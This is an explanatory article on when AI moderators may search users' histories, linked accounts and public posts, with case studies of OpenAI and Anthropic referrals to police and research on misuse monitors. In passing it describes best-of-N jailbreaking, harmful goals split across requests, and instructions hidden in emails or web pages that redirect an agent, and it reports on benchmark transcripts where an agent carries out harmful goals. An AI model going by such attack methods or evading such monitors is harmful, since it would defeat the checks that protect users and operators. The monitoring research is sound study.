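# When may an AI moderator investigate the people it screens?

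## What does it mean for an AI moderator to investigate a user?

An AI moderator is an automated system that screens users' requests or posts to an online service and can trigger action against those users. Social networks use such systems, as do chatbot companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). In request-only screening, the moderator judges a request by its text alone. In investigative screening, the moderator, or an employee who takes over the case, first gathers more information about the user, usually to work out what the user intends. This information might come from older conversations, other accounts or the open web. People disagree about when a company may investigate users this way, because such a search can uncover a planned attack but can also expose the private life of someone who wasn't planning one.

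Suppose a user asks, "How do I find out where someone lives?" Many people ask this for ordinary reasons, such as returning a wallet, serving court papers or posting a wedding invitation, but a few want to find someone who is hiding from them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most senders are probably curious or careful, so Claude can tell them what not to mix, and assuming malice would insult them. For the address question, the exercise might favour a general answer about public records and mutual friends, without looking up any particular person. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent rulebook for OpenAI's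 models, similarly tells the assistant to assume best intentions when a request is ambiguous, but to decline to hand over private details such as home addresses, even if they are somewhere online. A moderator can therefore decide how to handle many requests without knowing who is asking.

The moderator could look further. Earlier in the same conversation, the user wrote that his ex-girlfriend had moved out and blocked his number, which makes the question look worse. His account history has months of messages about a custody case in which he has to serve papers on her, which makes it look better. A second account, apparently his, has a question about following a car without being noticed. In a public post, someone with his name mentions writing a crime novel about a stalker, but this may be a different man. Each finding changes the likely interpretation of the question, and it's still unclear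 whether the final interpretation is right.

A real case from before chatbots is similar. As the New Hampshire Supreme Court recounted in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003), Liam Youens placed five orders with Docusearch, an online information service, between late July and early September 1999. He asked for Amy Boyer's date of birth, social security number, employer (twice) and home address. A Docusearch subcontractor got her workplace by lying to her on the phone. In October Youens drove there and shot her dead, then killed himself. Police later found that he had kept a website that referred to stalking and killing her. According to *The Amy Boyer Case*, by the US privacy group EPIC, the site also detailed plans to murder her whole family.

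Checking Youens's order history would have turned up five orders about one woman, and a web search that found the site might have turned up the plan. But a debt collector's orders could look much like his, and even without investigating him, Docusearch could have refused to sell a private person's work address to a stranger.

### Five scopes of search

The scope of a search is how far the moderator looks. Each wider scope exposes something new about the user, and usually about other people too.

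| Scope | What the moderator consults | What it newly exposes about the user | Who else it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The text of one message | The question and any details in it | Anyone the message names |
| Conversation | The surrounding messages in the same exchange | Reasons, circumstances, tone | People whose stories or messages the user has pasted in |
| Account history | Past conversations stored under the account | Months or years of health, work, money and family matters | Relatives, friends, colleagues, anyone who shares the account |
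| Linked accounts | Accounts attributed to the same person, on one service or several | Parts of life the user kept separate, and the link itself | The real owner of a wrongly linked account |
| External traces | Information found outside the service, such as public posts | Things the user said elsewhere, to a different audience | Contacts, relatives, people with the same name |

A user's account history can reveal much more personal information than a single conversation. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had used their European data rights to obtain copies. The average participant had about 460 conversations, and 35% of all conversations contained personal data, or roughly 160 per person. Information about family or friends appeared in 12.8% of turns (a turn is one prompt and its answer) and health information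 in 11.7%. Participants were fairly heavy users, since the study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The figures are approximate because a language model did the labelling, and on personal data it was right 79% of the time when checked against human annotators.

The pattern is similar in other logs, though. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports personal information in 34.5% of about 1.24 million user messages, and it appeared in people's later interactions as well as their first ones. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. A moderator that opens a whole history to check one question about an address will very likely also read about somebody's symptoms.

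Some of the information the moderator finds is about people who never consented. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a user writes about someone else, that person also becomes a subject of the information. The ex-girlfriend in the example may never have opened a chatbot, and an investigation meant to protect her would still go through his account of their relationship.

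An AI moderator may also attribute one person's words to another. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed around a single user but end up involving several people. Families and groups of friends share these assistants, which can mistake a third person's words for the main user's input. In an ordinary chatbot, that mistake might lead to a confusing answer, but a moderator searching an account history could hold a flatmate's question about knives against the account holder.

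### From trigger to action

An investigation has four steps: a trigger, which is the sign that must be present before a wider search begins; the search itself; an inference about what the user intends; and an action, which may be to do nothing. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* mentions both automated classifiers and user reports as ways of finding possible violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a sequence in which automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it includes the staff review because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing "intent or nuance".

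Each step can go wrong separately, so it helps to distinguish them. A sensible trigger can set off a search far wider than the suspicion warrants. A narrow, careful search can still end in a bad guess about the user, and a good guess can lead to the wrong action.

The actions vary widely in severity. In the mildest case, the user gets a more cautious answer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that holds back harmful details, tries to de-escalate or steers towards something safer when earlier messages give cause for concern. The man asking about the address might get general advice and never notice the difference. OpenAI also lists more severe actions, such as warnings, limits on sharing content and loss of access to its products. A ban can extend to the same user's other accounts, which assumes that the company has linked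 them correctly. The most severe action is a referral, in which a company reports a user to the police or another authority. A referral can lead to an arrest, which the user can't undo by appealing to the company.

A search can intrude even when no action follows. Cheon and colleagues explain why using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory describes any flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves (in confidence, say, or by consent). Changing any element creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. People write to a chatbot to get an answer, so the purpose changes when a detection system scans the text for danger. When an employee reads it to decide whether to call the police, the recipient changes too. Even if the employee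 closes the case without penalizing the user, a stranger has read about the break-up.

How much this counts depends on what one assumes conversations are for. Cheon and colleagues assume that they exist only to produce responses and that every other use needs a justification. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice. Someone who regards abuse screening as part of the service would probably say the intrusion begins when a person reads the text. Even Cheon and colleagues accept detection and review to prevent abuse, provided the company discloses their scope and standards.

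An AI moderator can investigate a user without a person reading the user's messages. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for business customers in which software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert. No employee sees the text unless the customer chooses to share it (images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception). This makes the search much less exposing, but it is still a search, and OpenAI can act against the customer based on the alert. Whether a gain in safety justifies an intrusion is a question for the proportionality test, the legal test that weighs a measure's aim and necessity against the harm it does.

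### Intent, and what people confuse with it

*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a review of how social networks police abuse, uses Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger's definition of intention as a mental state made up of belief, desire and value. The man in the example intends to confront his ex-girlfriend if he believes the address will take him to her, wants to go, and sees some worth in going. Nobody can observe this mental state directly, so courts and companies infer it from outward evidence, such as a signature as evidence that someone means to enter a contract. The review concludes that current methods cannot reliably infer intent from short text without enough context. It suggests a user's history as one source of context, but warns that more context brings more privacy problems.

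Capability, unlike intent, concerns what a person could do with the answer. An address is equally useful to a process server and a stalker. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built *OpenSafeIntent*, a set of test prompts for language models, around the difference between capability and intent. They wrote 115 tasks in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, keeping the subject and level of detail as constant as they could. Each task's three versions involve the same capability, but the right response changes. However, the prompts convey intent through their wording. A stalker can leave out the reason for asking, which makes the request identical to an innocent one.

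People also say violent things without meaning them. The review of abuse policing gives the example of a sentence threatening to kill someone over unwashed dishes, which the automated classifier ToxicBERT flagged as a threat. People can be angry or in despair without planning to act on it. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations treats signs of distress and signs of harmful intent together, as grounds for more care. Confusing the two probably does little damage if the only result is a gentler answer, but it matters a great deal which one the moderator has found if the result is a police visit.

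The last confusion is between identifying a user's intent and predicting what the user will do. OpenAI's reviewers consider whether flagged activity breaks the rules, and also whether it indicates that a user "may carry out an act of violence". The second judgment is a forecast, which can be wrong even when a search correctly identifies the user's present intent. A man may intend to confront his ex-girlfriend and then lose his nerve, and someone who asks an idle question in March may form a plan in May.

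### Errors, and the two worries

Three terms help describe how often a screen goes wrong. Suppose that one of the 1,000 people who send the address question is dangerous, and that the screen flags that person and ten others (the numbers are invented). The base rate is the share of all screened users who are dangerous, here one in 1,000. The false positive rate is the share of harmless users whom the screen flags, here ten out of 999, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged users who are dangerous, here one in eleven.

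There are two opposed worries about AI moderators investigating users. One is that a moderator that checks only the request will miss a plan spread over time. OpenAI argues that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and that people can spread an attack over several accounts or disguise it as routine research. Youens's orders fit that description. The more recent shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which people often cite for the same worry, fits less well because OpenAI had already found the shooter's conversations. It suspended the account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people. The dispute is mostly about how OpenAI responded to what it found.

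The other worry is that a moderator free to search will investigate everyone, including people who have only written something alarming. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman for making written threats after she told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun and Anthropic contacted the authorities. Her messages at least contained a threat. A moderator that needs no threat before it searches has no reason to limit itself to people who make them. If it opened the account history of everyone who asked how to find an address, then on the numbers above it would go through the health, money and family troubles of 999 harmless people to find one dangerous person, whom it might still misjudge.

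## What do AI companies search now, and what happened in the known cases?

At OpenAI, software examines everyone's activity, and employees examine the small part that gets flagged. This should reassure most of the 999 harmless people who ask for an address, since no employee reads about their health or money unless something is flagged. After a flag, though, the search can become much broader, and OpenAI stated few limits on its scope when describing the process in April 2026.

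### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden material. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold for a flag, so an outsider can't tell whether one violent sentence is enough or whether it takes repeated ones over a week.

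OpenAI staff who review a flag may look past the conversation to "any relevant patterns of behavior over time", which could mean three similar messages from the same week or a year of chats. The limits OpenAI describes apply to the reviewers, who have restricted access to user data, work inside secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. In the address example, a reviewer who looked back over the account would find the custody case as well as the blocked phone number, which is probably the best argument for letting reviewers read more than the flagged line.

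A reviewer can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate it. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which OpenAI uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI keeps this stage for a small share of cases. It says the investigation brings in "additional context and expertise" but doesn't explain where the context comes from. It could come from the rest of the account, linked accounts or the open web.

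Two of the possible outcomes, a ban and a referral, depend on different judgments. OpenAI bans users for breaking its rules, closing their accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. A referral requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and most bans for violence never lead to one. OpenAI has made its referral criteria more flexible, so a referral no longer requires the user to have written down the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The flexible criteria should catch people who are careful about what they type, but reviewers have to infer more about a user's plans, which gives them more reason to search old conversations.

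OpenAI has since added some milder steps. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would answer more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. The software will therefore act on more than the current request, with a consequence that most users could accept. OpenAI did not define a warning sign and said it was still working on how to recognize one reliably.

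### Over 200 referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president whose letter on the Tumbler Ridge shooting is discussed below, says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. That works out to roughly one referral per million users that quarter, or fewer.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with any earlier quarter. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations the referrals were drawn from, which is the most important omission for judging the search. If staff read 400 people's chats to make 200 referrals, the flags were well targeted, but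 if they read 400,000, they went through about 2,000 people's chats for each referral. Without knowing how many of the 200 turned out to be joking or writing fiction, nobody outside the company can work out the precision of its referrals.

OpenAI reports on its *Trust & transparency* page that governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data, plus 28 emergency requests, from January to June 2026. That is about 29 a month, compared with at least 67 referrals a month in the following quarter. The periods differ and one request can cover several accounts, but OpenAI seems to be referring users to the police on its own initiative more than twice as often as governments ask it for what users wrote. Both numbers are tiny next to the 126,597 reports it made from January to June to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. That kind of screening can run at such a scale partly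 because software can often recognize a known abuse image without anyone guessing at the user's plans.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support. Rijo describes one, about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, apparently that of the former Goldman Sachs analyst described below.

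Fifty-four days before 13 August is 20 June, and deputies arrested the analyst in May. If the Florida report is about him, both of OpenAI's examples predate July, so neither is one of the 200.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

A moderator can search an account's history only if somebody has kept it. Many businesses that build on AI models have zero data retention contracts, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the replies. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require an exception. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that businesses had to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days if they wanted to use either of its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

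Anthropic's main concern was cyberattacks. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". One such attack is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Each version might look like an ordinary failed request, and only someone who can see all of them will notice the attack. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios another example, in which a user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

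Business customers objected, and many declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to expose its questions. Customers also had reason to worry that an attacker could steal the stored data or a court could demand it. Anthropic had predicted in its risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

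Anthropic then softened the rule. Under a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to launch in autumn 2026, customers with zero retention would still have to keep 30 days of conversations, but on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Automated systems supplied by Anthropic would monitor them. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping anything. OpenAI previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, at about the same time. Within a few months, Anthropic had accepted that software could search conversations it didn't hold itself. That weakens the case for at least the part of the original rule that put the conversations on Anthropic's servers, although neither company has yet explained in detail how its software will work.

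Anthropic can keep content it flags for up to two years, and reviewers it approves can read that content through a logged process. According to its support documents, quoted by Dellinger (2026) in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*, the company generally discloses user information in response to government requests only under valid legal process, unless it believes there is an emergency in which quick disclosure may prevent imminent physical harm or death. Markus Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that the policies set out what Anthropic may do but leave out who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, and what happens to the conversations that staff read and don't report.

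### Public posts and other accounts

OpenAI's investigators look outside ChatGPT, at least when they are investigating organised groups. The clearest examples are in the company's threat reports on propaganda and scam networks. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts. It led investigators to a much larger operation built around a supposed research institute in Israel, whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI could hardly have written the report's section on the group's activity outside its AI tools from chat logs alone.

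OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reproduces a golf-themed message that a scam network posted on Facebook. The scammers were replying to a user who had nothing to do with them, so the investigation also took in a bystander's post. The reports also show OpenAI connecting accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had come back after an earlier disruption, and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that the company banned together.

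An influence campaign's posts are meant to be public, so comparing them with the campaign's ChatGPT accounts exposes little that its operators wanted to keep private. Looking up a person who has written something alarming about an ex-girlfriend could expose more, and OpenAI's April description of its process for violence doesn't mention public posts. The table lists what OpenAI has said about each kind of search.

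| Search | Who carries it out at OpenAI | What OpenAI's descriptions leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages and behaviour in general | Software | What raises a flag |
| Recent chats, to decide whether to answer cautiously | Software | What counts as a warning sign |
| The conversation around a flagged message, and behaviour over time | Trained staff | How far back they read |
| Deeper investigation of serious cases | Staff, with experts on difficult cases | The criteria, and which records they open |
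| Other accounts of a banned user | A detection system, perhaps with staff | How it matches accounts to a person |
| Public posts and websites | Investigators, in propaganda and scam cases | Whether they do this to individuals suspected of planning violence |

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its software had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. Human reviewers had to decide whether to tell the police as well, and OpenAI chose only to ban the account. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister the following February that, based on what it could see at the time, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

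The decision seems to have been contested inside the company. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to call the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm on the victims' side of the lawsuits against OpenAI, so it has an interest in this version. It also reports OpenAI's reason for caution, that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That is a reasonable worry about referrals in general, though it looks terrible in this case.

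On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed eight people, injured about 25, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives these casualty figures. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return, and gave that account to the police too.

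Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February and afterwards called the meeting "disappointing", as *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds that the automated systems use. She also described the more flexible referral criteria and said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under them if it discovered the account today. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes the apology that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to the town in April for not alerting the police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

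OpenAI's software had already found the account and people had read it, so a wider search wasn't needed to find it. The people who read it disagreed about what to do. A lower threshold for referring accounts to the police would have changed the outcome of the review without any further searching. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the shooting, because it depends on what the police would have found and done eight months earlier.

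A wider search might still have helped the reviewers who were unsure. Older chats or public posts could have revealed the target or date they lacked, or suggested that the teenager had a grim imagination but no plan. The argument for linking accounts is more specific. If OpenAI had matched the second account to the banned user, it could have closed that account, or read it and had another chance to call the police. But O'Leary does not say what the second account contained. If it held only homework questions, finding it would have let OpenAI enforce the ban but revealed nothing about the attack. OpenAI found the account only after it had a name to search for, which suggests that its automatic matching relied on signs the shooter had avoided.

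OpenAI also had a narrower option, which was to recheck old bans whenever its threshold changed. Staff had already read that material once, so rereading it would expose very little that is new. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, the company had a file that met them and had not gone back to check it.

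### The former Goldman Sachs analyst

In May 2026 OpenAI sent the FBI an emergency disclosure about a 25-year-old Florida man who had been a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs. The FBI passed it to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. According to the arrest documents quoted in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), he had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend. Once he said he would do it before the end of the month, and another time he said he would do it when she returned from a cruise. He described a murder-suicide plan, said he was tracking her schedule, and listed a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun he had bought.

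The messages covered about two months. Detectives compared them with anonymous harassing messages the woman had saved and found details that pointed to him, according to court records cited in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). On 13 August he pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor.

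Request-only screening could have flagged this man without his account history, because his message that he would kill a particular woman by the end of the month was an explicit threat. The history added a reason to believe him. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* quotes a Palm Beach Post report in which a deputy who read the logs said that they weren't "vague emotional outbursts" and showed a pattern of rehearsal and planning. A single message would not have supported that judgment. As in the Brazilian case, however, the logs held only the man's side of the conversations. ChatGPT's replies might have shown whether it was calming him down, encouraging him or treating the whole thing as a story, and a deputy trying to tell rehearsal from fantasy would presumably want to know that.

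The account history was still unreliable in places. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that, according to his lawyer, he owned no guns, contrary to what he told ChatGPT. Reading more of his chats would not have settled this, because if he was lying about owning a rifle, he could have kept lying for months. The strongest evidence was on the victim's phone, which the police could search but OpenAI could not. She had a stream of anonymous threats, and OpenAI had an account whose details matched them. It's hard to think of a better case for a referral, and it did not depend on OpenAI searching the web.

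The referral may have come late. Asia Business Daily dates the conversation about killing her to March. If he set the end-of-the-month deadline then, it had passed weeks before OpenAI contacted the FBI. He was harassing her in the meantime, even if the missed deadline could suggest that he was never going to act on the threat. A quicker review of the first explicit threat would have helped her more than a longer look at his history.

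### Two threats typed to Claude

The Florida woman whom police arrested in September 2026 wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. Just after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Dellinger, citing a local report of the arrest record, writes that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages and that human reviewers judged them serious enough to report. She was charged with making written threats of violence, for which prosecutors can seek up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told investigators she used Claude like a "diary".

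Anthropic had made another referral about six weeks earlier, which Brinsa describes from reporting by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

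In both cases the threat was in the text, so a narrower search would have found it. It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have looked further before it called the police. A year of furious entries that the woman never acted on would support the diary explanation, while a shift from insults to guns over a fortnight would count against her. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the company's software flagged her chat logs for review, but Dellinger mentions only the specific messages, so it isn't clear how much the reviewers read.

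The case for a long search is weak when a threat is this explicit and imminent. Anthropic could not find out from her chats whether the gun existed, and she might have used it while staff were still reading. The four days between the August threat and the call to the police are hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless staff spent them working out whether the man meant it. But a search that might clear someone is worth more when that person could face a felony charge than when they could only have their account paused. A reviewer could perhaps call the police first, then check the recent history immediately and pass on anything that suggests the threat wasn't serious.

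### The stalking lawsuit

In the last case, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. Most of what follows is her allegation, as the lawyer Ho (2026) summarizes it in *A California Court Just Ordered OpenAI to Ban a User From ChatGPT*. The man generated dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. He also used ChatGPT to encode a death threat to her family. Police arrested him on four felony counts, and a criminal court found him mentally incompetent to stand trial.

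His account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar who followed the case, thinks the second title likely refers to the man's theories about sleep apnoea and the loss of oxygen to a foetus, not to a plan to suffocate anyone. A reviewer who read only the titles would have seen part of his account history and probably still misread it. Opening the conversation would have intruded further, but it could have removed a false suspicion. Volokh's reading doesn't explain the other title or the rest of the man's alleged conduct.

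OpenAI had already flagged the account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and banned it. It upheld the ban on appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologized to the man for the inconvenience. The woman later sent the company a detailed report of the abuse. OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and, she alleges, did nothing. On 13 April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man locked out until a hearing in May. The order was temporary and did not settle whether her allegations were true. The man was not a party to the case and had no chance to argue against the order.

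The weapons flag may have misidentified a real problem. A reviewer who checked only whether the man was building a weapon could have restored the account in good faith without seeing any of the pages about his ex-girlfriend. Reading his whole history might have turned up the fake reports, along with everything he had written about his health. After the woman complained, OpenAI had her name and knew what the reports looked like, so it could have searched his account for only her name and similar reports.

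## Does looking beyond the request reveal intent more accurately?

A moderator that reads more of what a user has written catches more harmful plans. The evidence for this is fairly good when the moderator reads the conversation around a request, and thinner when it reads older conversations. It is much less clear that reading more reduces mistakes about harmless people. Some kinds of history make an AI model too lenient and others make it too suspicious, and AI agents that investigate a case often miss the evidence that should decide it.

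### The rest of the conversation

A moderator that reads one message at a time can miss a harmful goal split across several ordinary-looking requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how well automated monitors detect this, using about 6,200 transcripts they built of an AI agent working for a user with tools such as email and web search. In some transcripts, the user has split up a harmful goal. In others, the user is not at fault, and the agent comes across a malicious instruction that an outsider has hidden in an email or a web page.

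The study ran 17 monitor set-ups on the transcripts and marked a window in each harmful one. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A good monitor raises its first flag inside the window, because an earlier flag is a guess and a later one comes after the harm is done.

The table shows results for four of the set-ups on the split-up goals, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. Each set-up could flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

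| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful transcripts it flags | Harmful transcripts it first flags inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message | The action in that message | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far | The purpose of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far | The assistant's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another step picks out from everything so far | The quotations | 93% | 50% |

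The first and third rows are the fairest comparison, because both monitors judged the assistant's latest action and only the amount of text differed. The monitor that saw the whole conversation caught many more of the harmful transcripts, and its timing was better. The monitor in the second row had to work out what all the tasks were for, which is close to asking what the user intends. It caught slightly more but flagged at the right time in only one transcript in six.

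Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Some were only slightly early, and when Pramod and colleagues allowed a margin of four messages, the timing scores of five set-ups rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. But of the 21 early flags they inspected, many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had happened. The people in these transcripts did go on to do harm, but a harmless user could have written the same opening messages and would have set off the same flag. This hardly matters if the flag only makes the answer more cautious, but it matters a lot if it gives the moderator access to the user's account history.

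The benchmark also measures whether the agent does harm, which is slightly different from what the user intends. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the assistant refuses at the first harmful step, and they counted any flag on these as a false alarm. Most of the models they tried as monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions. Those flags are mistakes if the monitor's job is to stop the agent from doing harm, but a company that wants to know about the user might consider them correct, since the user did ask. Every transcript covers a single interaction, so the benchmark doesn't test whether searching last month's chats would reveal intent more accurately.

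In May 2026 OpenAI reported gains within single conversations too, after training ChatGPT to take more account of earlier warning signs in long ones. Safe responses improved by 50% in test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. ChatGPT could already see these whole conversations, so the gain came from using the same text better. Before a company gives a moderator access to more of a user's life, it could check whether the moderator makes good use of the conversation it already has.

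### Older conversations

The same update lets ChatGPT carry some information about danger from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, about earlier exchanges that may matter in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalize answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a summary, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

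In the address example, a summary might record that the user talked about hurting his ex-girlfriend. If he came back a week later and asked only how to find someone's address, ChatGPT would have a reason to be careful.

In tests that ran across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave 52% more safe responses in cases of harm to others and 39% more in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are relative gains, and OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 60 of 100 test conversations, a 52% gain would bring it to about 91, but if it had started at 20, it would reach only about 30. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. OpenAI also trained the model to use this context more carefully at the same time, so the gains reflect both the summaries and the training.

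OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT became wary of someone harmless. In ordinary chats, the company found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most people, but ordinary chats are the easy case. A summary is riskiest for someone with an alarming history and an innocent explanation, such as a novelist who spent a month working out how a stalker would think.

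The summaries can also be wrong. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI describes them as generally accurate, which seems fair, but the factuality average could come from many trivial errors or a smaller number of serious ones. If a summary said that a user had threatened his ex-girlfriend when a character in his novel had made the threat, the error would count against him in every relevant conversation until the summary expired.

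Researchers outside OpenAI have measured how much an account's history helps detect misuse spread over separate sessions. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session alone and caught 44.6% of the misuse. Another judged the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions together and caught 72.0%. Precision fell only slightly, from 96.2% to 94.5%.

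Those precision figures make both detectors look better than they would in real use, because Isak and Dressman used a balanced test set and very few real users are dangerous. If half the scenarios were misuse, the figures imply that the first detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones and the second about 4%. Looking across sessions caught around 60% more misuse and roughly doubled the false alarms. Among the 999 harmless people who ask for an address, that would mean about 42 wrong flags instead of 18. The real number might be lower, since some of the harmless scenarios were failed attempts at misuse, which are harder to distinguish from actual misuse than ordinary chats are.

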